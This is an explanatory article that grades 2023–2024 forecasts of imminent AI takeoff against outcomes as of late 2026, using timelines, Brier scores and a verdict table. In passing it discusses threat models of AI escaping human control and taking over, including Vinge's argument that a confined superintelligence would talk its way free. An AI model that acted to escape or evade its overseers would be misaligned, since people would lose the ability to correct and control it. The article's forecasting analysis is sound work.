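# How the 2023 and 2024 forecasts of imminent AI takeoff fared, and what they show about forecasting AI

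## What is an AI takeoff, and how is a forecast of one judged?

An AI takeoff is the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. A fast takeoff would take months or less, and a slow one would take years.

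The idea of an AI takeoff dates from the 1960s. It reached a wide public in 2023 and 2024, when a number of researchers, executives and commentators predicted that AI would soon improve itself into superintelligence or escape human control. The takeoffs they expected by the end of 2025 did not happen, but forecasts for 2026, 2027 or 2028 remain open. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates earlier. They now expect AI that can take over AI research to arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows the work down.

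### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

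Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for Good's loop, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI risk since the early 2000s, described it as growth through "cognitive reinvestment", like an investor reinvesting returns. Good's argument shows that the loop is possible, but not how much AI would improve in each round. A takeoff depends on those gains not shrinking too quickly.

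The loop also need not start at any particular moment. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reserves the term for the stage at which humans are increasingly out of the loop and progress keeps speeding up further progress. Forecasters have therefore marked out steps along the way. The AI Futures Project, the group to which Lifland belongs, uses three:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
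- A Superhuman AI Researcher is the equivalent for research as a whole. The company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human ones and no AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

Three measurements help forecasters judge how near these steps are, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses all three. Uplift is how much faster people work with AI than without it. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, such as half the time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so tripling the computing power and doubling the algorithms' efficiency multiplies effective compute by six. Turning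 any of these measurements into a date requires a further assumption. For example, Lifland et al. concede that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge largely popularized the other common name for the explosion, "the singularity". John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for accelerating technological progress in general. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) tied it to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which, Vinge argued, existing models of the world would no longer apply. Vinge also wrote that if no singularity was coming, people would see improvements in computer hardware slow in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work.

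### Arrival, speed and control

Vinge makes three separate claims in his essay: superhuman intelligence would arrive within about thirty years, the change might then come "in the blink of an eye", and it would be beyond any hope of control. Any one of them could be true without the others.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as AGI, while a takeoff forecast is about how fast AI advances after that. One can consistently expect AGI in 2027 and a takeoff lasting a decade, or AGI in 2050 and a takeoff lasting weeks. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Eli Lifland's January 2026 forecast put full coding automation about a year and a half later than the group's model did, but TED-AI a year and a half earlier than the model did, because Lifland thought the model's takeoff was too slow.

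Whether humans keep control is a separate question. Good treated control as a condition that might or might not hold, while Vinge thought it would fail. He argued that a person locked in a house by owners who think a million times more slowly would surely, over years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. He also thought that building strict rules into the machine would not help, because the rules would make it less capable and competitors would prefer the version without them. For grading the warnings of 2023 and 2024, an escape means an AI system acting outside the environment its operators meant to confine it to. This is narrower than a takeover, and a system far short of superintelligence could do it.

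The forecasting platform Metaculus, which pools estimates from anyone who takes part, asks these questions separately. In late October 2026, its forecasters expected the first general AI system in November 2030. They expected 28 months between a weaker form of AGI and superintelligence, with the middle half of the estimates running from about 8 months to nearly 10 years. They gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI, which is a much more extreme outcome than loss of control. They also expected the weaker form of AGI in September 2027, and adding 28 months puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI. These forecasts are medians, which need not add up exactly, and a different and much smaller group answered the question about speed. Still, a commenter had pointed out a similar mismatch in March 2023, under Chris_Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts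 Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*.

Even "timelines" can mean the time until any of several events. Mowshowitz lists six, including a system with particular capabilities, an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and visible takeover by AI. A forecaster who says "2027" may not disagree with one who says "2035", because they may be predicting different events.

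### Why expectations jumped

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023, giving most people their first chance to try such a system. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, from 2023, reported that in a year the Metaculus date for general AI had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031, and the date for weak AGI from October 2042 to January 2026, probably because of advances in language models. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, whereas the date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts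 Survey*. But ChatGPT doesn't account for all of the change. New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) put the weak-AGI date at 2033 in April 2022 and then at 2029, and New Savanna (2022) found it at 30 October 2027 on 9 December, nine days after ChatGPT came out. So about 15 years of the 17-year shift in the weak-AGI date came before most people had formed a view of ChatGPT and before GPT-4 was released.

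### What a gradable forecast contains

A forecast that others can grade has four parts: an event, a date, a probability, and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for judging whether the event happened. Good supplied an event, a deadline (the end of the century) and a rough probability (more than half). Vinge noted a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years, and so named calendar years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Yet the abstract of the same essay gives the deadline as "within thirty years", which ran out in 2023. Depending on which passage is graded, Vinge's forecast has either already failed or remains open until 2030. It's also unclear what probability "surprised" stands for.

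How much detail proper criteria need is plain from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question on a betting site that uses play money. A single, unified system must do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, by text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask it;
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
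- average 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The question resolves on a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts, whichever comes first. In early December 2026, the median forecast on the original question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was 15 April 2030.

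A forecast date for "AGI" is of little use until one has read the exact criteria, because precise criteria can make the date depend on one narrow task. An AI that could do every desk job in the world but could not put together a toy Ferrari would count as TED-AI but fail this test. The weak-AGI question has a similar problem because it requires the system to learn to explore *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick said in February 2026 that AI systems had met the other three conditions and only the game was left. If Mollick was right, the date on that question had by then become largely a forecast of when an AI would meet the video game condition.

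Loose criteria are worse. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required the event to be "agreed upon by industry experts", and one bettor refused to stake more on those terms because industry experts are biased. Dates can be just as ambiguous. Manifold had to retitle *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* because "by 2025" might mean the start or end of the year. Some forecasts need a fifth part, a condition. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies impose one, the forecast no longer applies and nobody can fairly mark it wrong. This is reasonable only if the forecaster states the condition beforehand.

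### The median and the most likely year

A forecaster can summarise a forecast with a single date by giving its median or its mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the mode is the single most likely year. The two coincide when the probability spreads evenly on both sides of a peak. AI timelines rarely have that shape, because the event cannot happen in the past but could happen decades after the peak, or never. Statisticians call the long stretch of small probabilities on the late side a right tail.

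Take an invented forecaster at the start of 2025:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 12% | 17% |
| 2027 | 18% | 35% |
| 2028 | 13% | 48% |
| 2029 | 9% | 57% |
| 2030 | 7% | 64% |
| 2031–2035 | 16% | 80% |
| 2036–2050 | 12% | 92% |
| Later or never | 8% | – |

The most likely year for AGI is 2027, but the median falls in early 2029. This forecaster thinks it 65% likely that 2027 will end without AGI, so that outcome would not refute the forecast. Real forecasts have the same shape. On the Metaculus question in October 2026, a quarter of the probability fell in the roughly two and a half years before the median, and the next quarter was spread over nearly six years after it.

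The distinction between mode and median caused confusion over *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI passes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. That year was the group's mode when they published in April 2025, but their medians were later, at 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and 2031 for Lifland. When the group published a new model that December, several newspapers compared its output with the old 2027 date and reported a long postponement. As the AI Futures Project complained, they were comparing a median-type figure with a mode. Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of around two and a half years. The newspapers' mistake was understandable, since the group admits that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently, and a year in a title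 is hard to read as one possibility among many.

### Scoring a forecast

Once the deadline has passed, the usual way to score a probability comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to settle a dispute among meteorologists, by then more than half a century old, over how to tell a good forecast from a bad one. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is

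(*p* − *x*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance of takeoff by some deadline, another gives 10%, and takeoff does not come. The first scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 and the second (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Had takeoff come, the scores would be the other way round. Anyone who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Good's "more probable than not" therefore earns something between 0.25 and 1, and nobody can narrow it down further because Good gave no number.

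Squaring the gap has a useful consequence: it pays to be honest. If a forecaster really believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, the score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on what they announce, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.21 if they announce 30% and 0.57 if they announce 90%. Exaggerating to attract attention therefore worsens the score on average, as does understating a real worry to look sober.

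Scoring rewards accurate probabilities only on average, so one result cannot show whether either forecaster's probabilities are reliable. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often such events happen, so that about nine in ten of the things they call 90% likely come true. The 90% forecaster who scored 0.81 may still be well calibrated, since about one in ten such forecasts should fail. The 10% forecaster may say 10% about every dramatic event, and will score well until one of them happens. The missed date is still evidence against the higher forecast.

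Even 20 forecasts may not be enough to distinguish a well-calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 independent events a 90% chance, 16 or more will happen about 96% of the time. If an overconfident forecaster gives the same 90% to events that really have a 75% chance, 16 or more will still happen about 41% of the time. Forecasts about AI are also not independent, since twenty predictions that all depend on how quickly language models improve will tend to be right or wrong together.

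A first takeoff can happen only once, so nobody can build a track record of forecasting it. But graders can check the smaller claims that lead up to it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this for their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the measurable quantities were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%. This result is much more informative than the absence of superintelligence at the end of 2025, because the scenario never predicted that superintelligence would arrive by then.

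## What was predicted in 2023 and 2024, and how has each prediction fared?

Jessica Taylor, a computer scientist and former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects public predictions about AI every year and grades them when their deadlines pass. *2023 in AI predictions* (Taylor, 2024) lists that year's predictions by deadline, and *2025 in AI predictions* adds verdicts on predictions with 2025 deadlines. Most of those overestimated AI, although Taylor notes that people who expect dramatic progress are also the most likely to make bold claims about the near future.

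Many of the entries are single social media posts that give no probability or resolution criteria, and some only report what other people expect. The verdict on such a post often depends on how one reads two or three words.

### Due by the end of 2025

In March 2023 someone posting as "the gears to ascension" predicted that the hard problem of alignment (making an AI's goals match what its makers intend) would "hit us like a train in 3 to 12 months". The poster also expected some long-awaited technical breakthroughs to start working at the same time, because researchers would have a weak AGI to apply to them. The problem had not hit that way by the end of March 2024. In a reply under Taylor's list, apparently the same person conceded having been "wrong about when" and offered a new guess of one to four years. The underlying idea, that alignment will become urgent very suddenly once AI is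 capable enough, had no deadline and remains untested.

John Pressman made nearly the opposite forecast that October, and it failed too. Pressman gave an 80% chance that within 6 to 12 months most parties would regard alignment as largely solved or on track to be, and that people would argue about competition and misuse instead. People were still arguing about alignment a year after that deadline. The 2025 statements that Taylor collected include David Krueger's expectation that "the real AI" will lead to human extinction and Gordon Worley's 70% chance that nobody will learn to steer AI within five years. Pressman's Brier score is 0.64, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

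Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, made the best-known prediction for 2025, in at least three versions. In March 2024, according to Inquirer's *Elon Musk* (2024), he posted that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" and that by 2029 it would probably be smarter than all humans combined. Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, interviewed him the following month. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes Musk as saying "probably around the end of next year". HeraldLIVE (2024) quotes a looser answer from the same interview: "probably next year, within two years." The first answer puts the deadline at December 2025, and the second extends it to April 2026.

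Taylor judged the March version "mostly false", but noted that it is hard to evaluate because AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse than most people at others. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from across the academic disciplines, which is probably more than any one person could score. But Taylor also judged that no AI could do even four of the tasks that the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up for a bet. At most, AI could perhaps pass the one on reading comprehension.

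Musk's claim was false at the end of 2025 if "smarter than any single human" means better than everyone at everything. If it means knowing about more subjects than any one person does, the claim was arguably true before he made it. His wording was clearer in 2025, when he defined digital superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything" and said it might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". By early December 2026, that forecast had less than four weeks left. "For sure" implies a probability of 100%, so a miss would get the worst possible Brier score of 1.

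In 2024 Victor Taelin, who founded the software firm Higher Order Company (HOC), offered to bet up to "100k" that HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as "an algorithm capable of proving theorems in a proof assistant as competently as ...". A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. This definition is far narrower than most definitions of AGI, but it is much easier to test, and Taylor graded the prediction false. During 2025 Taelin pushed his forecast back, saying AGI was more likely than not to come in 2026.

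Of the 2024 predictions about 2025 on Taylor's list, only Aidan McLau's included a probability. McLau gave a 60% chance that an "o-series model" would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The o-series was OpenAI's line of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical questions, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the forecast, and no AI solved another in 2025. McLau's Brier score is 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored.

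On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that they do not, because speeds can become infinite even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the AI relied more on others' work than the word "solves" suggests.

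McLau was wrong by a little over eight months. A strict grader must still mark the forecast as failed, and could also object that 10,000 agents are not "an o-series model". But in 2024, McLau's forecast was a better guide to how soon AI would do mathematics of this kind than a forecast that put it decades away. Much the same is true of Taelin's forecast. AI can now evidently prove theorems in a proof assistant at a very high level, but OpenAI demonstrated this, in September 2026, and Taelin had bet on HOC.

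Taylor's own prediction for 2025 underestimated AI progress. In 2023, language models struggled to write a sequence of 20 words with exactly two places where a word appears twice in a row and exactly two where a word appears three times in a row. Taylor guessed that AI might solve that exact prompt by July 2025 but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. Taylor later marked this prediction false, writing, "I underestimated LLM progress, especially from reasoning models."

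### Due in late 2026

In November 2023 the startup founder Siqi Chen wrote that in three years' time people would "either be dead or have a god as a servant". Three years later, people are alive and the AI systems they use make plain mistakes, so the prediction failed on any ordinary reading. It holds only if "god" is stretched to include a system that proves famous theorems on request. The prediction also excluded the actual outcome, in which people survived and AI became very powerful in some respects but remained fallible.

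That same month Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that the time left until weak AGI on Metaculus had "plummeted from 20 years to 3 in just 18 months". Taylor lists this under November 2026, but Tegmark was citing other people's forecast to argue that people should stop calling AGI a long-term possibility. The Metaculus date has since slipped to September 2027.

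Musk's statement from November 2023 is harder to grade. Asked about AI smarter than the smartest human, he chose a lower standard than beating people who have computers to help them, and gave three examples: a novel "as good as JK Rowling", new physics and new technology.

The world was "less than 3 years" from that point, Musk said, which makes it due by November 2026. It is unclear whether AI had to do all of these things or only one. The tests themselves are just as loose:

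- **The novel.** "As good as JK Rowling" could refer to sales, to the opinion of critics, or to readers who do not know who wrote what. An AI could pass one of these tests and fail another.
- **New physics.** The Navier–Stokes proof is a discovery about equations that physicists have used since the nineteenth century. A generous grader could count it. A strict one would want a new law or particle, confirmed by experiment.
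- **New technology.** This is the easiest to meet, since a slightly better algorithm is arguably a new technology.

Musk's prediction is best called undecidable, because a reader could fairly judge it true by the loosest of the three tests or false by requiring all three. Much of its force came from the strict reading. Four months later, Musk set a higher bar and an earlier date, predicting AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

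### *Situational Awareness* and its checkpoints

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) made the most detailed of the predictions that are still open. He had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, before publishing the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He uses "AGI" to mean a system that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer". The prediction could therefore come true even if robotics took longer or regulation slowed the use of AI in medicine or law.

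The argument extrapolates effective compute. The computing power used in leading training runs had been growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms had been contributing a similar gain. If both trends continued, effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, or roughly 100,000-fold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. The step from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 took a broadly similar increase. Aschenbrenner compares that step to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student, and infers that another of the same size should lead to systems that outperform people with doctorates.

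Aschenbrenner adds gains from what he calls "unhobbling". These changes let a model use abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools or a computer to use, or by allowing it to think for the equivalent of months instead of minutes. He expects them to turn the chatbot into something like a remote co-worker.

Anyone can roughly check the growth in effective compute, but the essay relies on an analogy with child development to get from that growth to AI that can do a job. The analogy doesn't show which abilities another 100,000-fold increase will bring. Aschenbrenner also saw "a very real chance things stall out", because models had already trained on much of the internet and repeating the same data stops helping after about 16 passes. The essay gives no overall probability. Its wording ranges from "strikingly plausible" to "We are on course for AGI by 2027", and Aschenbrenner adds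 that "the error bars are large". If 2027 ends without AGI, "on course" will have been wrong, but almost no outcome could show that "strikingly plausible" was wrong.

The intermediate claims are easier to grade, and several have come true. GPQA is a set of doctoral-level science questions. The best model scored about 60% on it in June 2024, compared with about 80% for experts in the relevant field. Aschenbrenner expected models to beat the test "in the next generation or two". In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach gives later scores of 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Aschenbrenner also wrote that a small amount of further training might teach models to plan, catch their own errors and think for longer. OpenAI released its first o-series model in September 2024.

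Aschenbrenner's forecast about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, was bolder at the time. He wrote that mainstream analysts expected revenue of perhaps $120–130 billion in 2025, but he thought it would obviously exceed $200 billion. Nvidia reported about $216 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2026.

Other predictions are close to their target dates. Aschenbrenner predicted a one-gigawatt training cluster in 2026. In September, the research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, estimated the largest operating AI data center at 946 megawatts of computing equipment, about 5% short. He also predicted that total AI investment would reach $1 trillion a year by 2027. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) finds that investment has so far exceeded the essay's projections. It also rates the growth of effective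 compute as on track, based on an earlier audit that found individual models within about half an order of magnitude of the trend. The scorecard warrants some caution. Its author discloses that AI probably wrote more than 30% of it, and also runs a website that publishes the grades.

Two of the checkpoints went badly. Extrapolating "very naively" from a doubling every six months, Aschenbrenner suggested that a big technology company might be earning AI revenue at an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. The highest figure in the scorecard is about $60 billion, as of March 2026. Aschenbrenner had allowed for lower revenue in a footnote, because models short of AGI take a lot of work to fit into a company's routines.

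The other wrong prediction was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade as the leading companies kept their algorithms secret. The scorecard marks this claim wrong, putting the best Chinese open models in mid-2026 only three to six months behind the leading closed ones. A commenter on the scorecard objected that open models are much further behind and that investors are clearly betting on the closed ones. Even if the leaders keep an advantage, open models have not faded, and much of the essay's case for guarding AI secrets assumed that they would.

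The scorecard leaves the main claim, AGI by 2027, open. Its author will mark the claim wrong if no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028. That is a weaker test than Aschenbrenner's own, which required AI to do the work fully. As of June 2026, the author had not decided how much counts as meaningful, and thought end-to-end research by AI remained undemonstrated. Aschenbrenner's date has looked less extreme since November, when Lifland and colleagues moved their own forecast to 2027.

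Aschenbrenner also forecast that millions of automated researchers could compress ten years of progress in algorithms "into a year or less", with superintelligence soon afterwards. Nobody can grade this forecast until the automated researchers exist.

### Other forecasts that remain open

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Amodei's definition. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It could do anything a person can do remotely, working unsupervised for days or weeks at a time. It would run as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human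 speed. Amodei summarised this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

This standard is much higher than Aschenbrenner's, and AI is meeting some parts of it before others. The Navier–Stokes proof meets the condition about unsolved theorems but is irrelevant to the one about novels.

In March 2025 Anthropic cited the same essay when it told the US government that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Amodei had given only a date that powerful AI "could come as early as", so if it has not arrived by the middle of 2027, Anthropic's forecast will have been wrong but his will not.

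Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood article in late 2025, proposed a way to settle it. The prediction is clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot automate AI research and development, the remote part of scientific research in most relevant fields, or the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance and took Anthropic to mean about 50%. With those probabilities, Greenblatt's Brier score will be 0.88 if it arrives on time and 0.004 if it does not, while Anthropic's will be 0.25 either way.

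Greenblatt also worked backwards from Anthropic's forecast to the milestones it would require. AI would need to make research engineers about five times as fast by September 2026, automate research engineering by December, and automate AI research as a whole by February 2027. Anthropic published an estimate in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This is well short of full automation, but the share has risen so quickly that it is hard to rule out full automation arriving later than forecast.

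In March 2025, Amodei made a nearer-term prediction that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. Taylor judged this false "in the relevant sense" as of September 2025, because the number of lines is a poor measure of useful work. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. By that measure, the prediction came true at one leading AI company within a year of its deadline, though Amodei had not limited it to Anthropic.

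Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In 2025 Legg pointed out that this "now means a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years!" Keeping the estimate at 50% after two years without AGI implies slightly more confidence about the years that remain. If Legg had originally put 10% on AGI arriving in 2024 or 2025, for example, its absence in those years should by itself have lowered the chance of AGI by 2028 to about 44%.

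OpenAI's July 2023 statement, *Introducing Superalignment*, is about superintelligence, not AGI. It acknowledged that superintelligence seemed far off but said it "could arrive this decade", which means by the end of 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts decades. This forecast is almost impossible to refute because "could" comes without a probability. OpenAI also set itself a goal that others can check, which was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024.

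Two other 2023 forecasts are specific enough to check. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the startup Inflection AI, described an AI that is given $100,000 and three months to try to make money from a new product. It would research the market, produce blueprints, find a manufacturer, negotiate the price and collect the revenue. Suleyman thought it "quite likely" that AI would do the majority of those tasks on its own within five years, so the deadline is the end of 2028.

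The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt gave a 50% chance that a 2030 language model, given five random theorem statements from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*, would prove more of them than the median mathematics faculty member at the University of California, San Diego, and do so faster. Anyone could run this comparison today. After the Navier–Stokes result, it would be surprising if the best AI lost. If it won, 50% for 2030 was too cautious.

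### Warnings without a date

The two best-known warnings of early 2023 set no deadline, so the absence of a catastrophe by the end of 2025 does not refute them. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter whose signatories, including Musk, called on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which the labs did not do. The signatories argued that the labs were racing to build systems nobody could reliably control, and asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" They did not say when loss of control would happen or how likely it was.

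A week later TIME published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. The essay predicts that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die." This prediction could fail only if someone built such a system in roughly those conditions and people survived, and if it came true, nobody would be left to assess it. Yudkowsky did not say that GPT-4 or its immediate successors would be the fatal system. The essay comes closest to giving a date when it describes the grief of a parent who sees a daughter lose her first tooth and thinks the child will not get the chance to grow up.

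On social media, Yudkowsky came closer to naming years. *2023 in AI predictions* includes a post asking when the last person was born who would ever "grow into being employable at intellectual labor", and suggesting 2016 or 2020. Taylor derived a deadline of about 2034 from this by assuming that some people start intellectual work at 18 and others at 14. Yudkowsky also asked who could still imagine a child born in 2023 going to college 17 years later, which gives 2040. Both questions are rhetorical, and the dates depend as much on Taylor's arithmetic as on what Yudkowsky wrote. Still, they suggest that Yudkowsky was not assuming the world would end by 2025.

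Whether AI systems have since acted outside their operators' control is a separate matter.

### How far opinion ranged

Forecasts of an imminent takeoff were at one end of a very wide range. *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 dialogue on the forum LessWrong, compared three researchers' forecasts of when AI would be able to do more than 99% of the jobs that people could then do entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of about 4 years. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy said about 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI about 40. Their medians fall around 2027, 2036 and 2063. All three followed the field closely. They were forecasting the same event, so differing definitions cannot explain the tenfold gap.

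None of those dates has passed. Kokotajlo gave an even chance of arrival after 2027, so his forecast would not be refuted if that year ended without it. By the end of 2025, he had moved his dates later. That same year, Erdil estimated about a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years.

Others expected much slower progress. The economist Robin Hanson said "Centuries" when asked how long it would be until AGI eclipses humans at almost all tasks. Roko Mijic, a LessWrong writer, told Hanson it would take about ten years. Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, and Brian Chau put the chance of AGI by then below 5%. Taylor added Hanson, Sanders and Chau to the list only after a commenter complained that it ignored people with long timelines. Several people estimated the chance that AI would be better at scientific research than the best human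 scientists by 2035, and many of them gave at least 50% and some at least 90%.

A low probability for AGI by 2043 is also a risky forecast, though it may look safer than a bold claim about 2025. If AGI on Sanders's definition arrived before 2043, a forecast of 1% would get a Brier score of 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible. Forecasts of slow progress take longer to score.

One of their claims has already proved wrong. Chau wrote in 2023 that AI progress was "slowing down or close to slowing down", and that economic forecasts should assume capabilities close to those of the day. The best score on GPQA, for example, has since risen from about 60% in mid-2024 to above 90%, and AI has solved a problem that mathematicians had worked on for generations. A commenter under Taylor's list was 80% confident that AI would need a breakthrough substantially bigger than the transformer, the design behind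 today's language models, to invent new things in science and technology in roughly the way humans do. This prediction may never be settled, because people can argue indefinitely about whether the training of reasoning models was such a breakthrough.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, made the forecast furthest from Yudkowsky's. He put the chance that AI takes over and causes human extinction in the next 100 years at one in ten million. He multiplied three guesses: 1 in 1,000 that a top AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, 1 in 100 that other AI systems fail to stop it, and 1 in 100 that it gains the means. The result looks more precise than it is, because none of the guesses is based on data. Changing each one to 1 in 10 would raise the estimate to one in a thousand.

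### Verdicts as of early December 2026

| Prediction | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The gears to ascension": alignment hits "like a train" | March 2024 | Failed |
| Pressman: most see alignment as nearly solved (80%) | October 2024 | Failed |
| Taylor: easy word puzzles still defeat AI | July 2025 | Failed, too slow |
| Musk: AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Failed on the strict reading |
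| Taelin: HOC has an AI that proves theorems as well as Taelin | End of 2025 | Failed; OpenAI showed the ability months later |
| McLau: AI solves a Millennium Prize problem (60%) | End of 2025 | Missed by eight months |
| Chen: "dead or have a god as a servant" | November 2026 | Failed |
| Musk: novels, new physics, new technology | November 2026 | Undecidable |
| Aschenbrenner: GPQA falls | Next model generation or two | Met |
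| Aschenbrenner: Nvidia revenue above $200 billion | End of 2025 | Met |
| Aschenbrenner: $100 billion a year in AI revenue at one company | Mid-2026 | Failed |
| Aschenbrenner: open models fade | No date | Failed so far |
| Aschenbrenner: AGI | End of 2027 | Open |
| Amodei: powerful AI as early as 2026 | No firm date; Anthropic later said early 2027 | Open |
| Legg: AGI (50%) | 2028 | Open |
| Suleyman: AI runs most of a small product business | End of 2028 | Open |
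| Musk: AI smarter than all humans combined | 2029 | Open |
| OpenAI: superintelligence "could arrive this decade" | 2029 or 2030 | Open, but almost impossible to fail |
| Steinhardt: AI beats median mathematics faculty (50%) | 2030 | Open, probably too slow |
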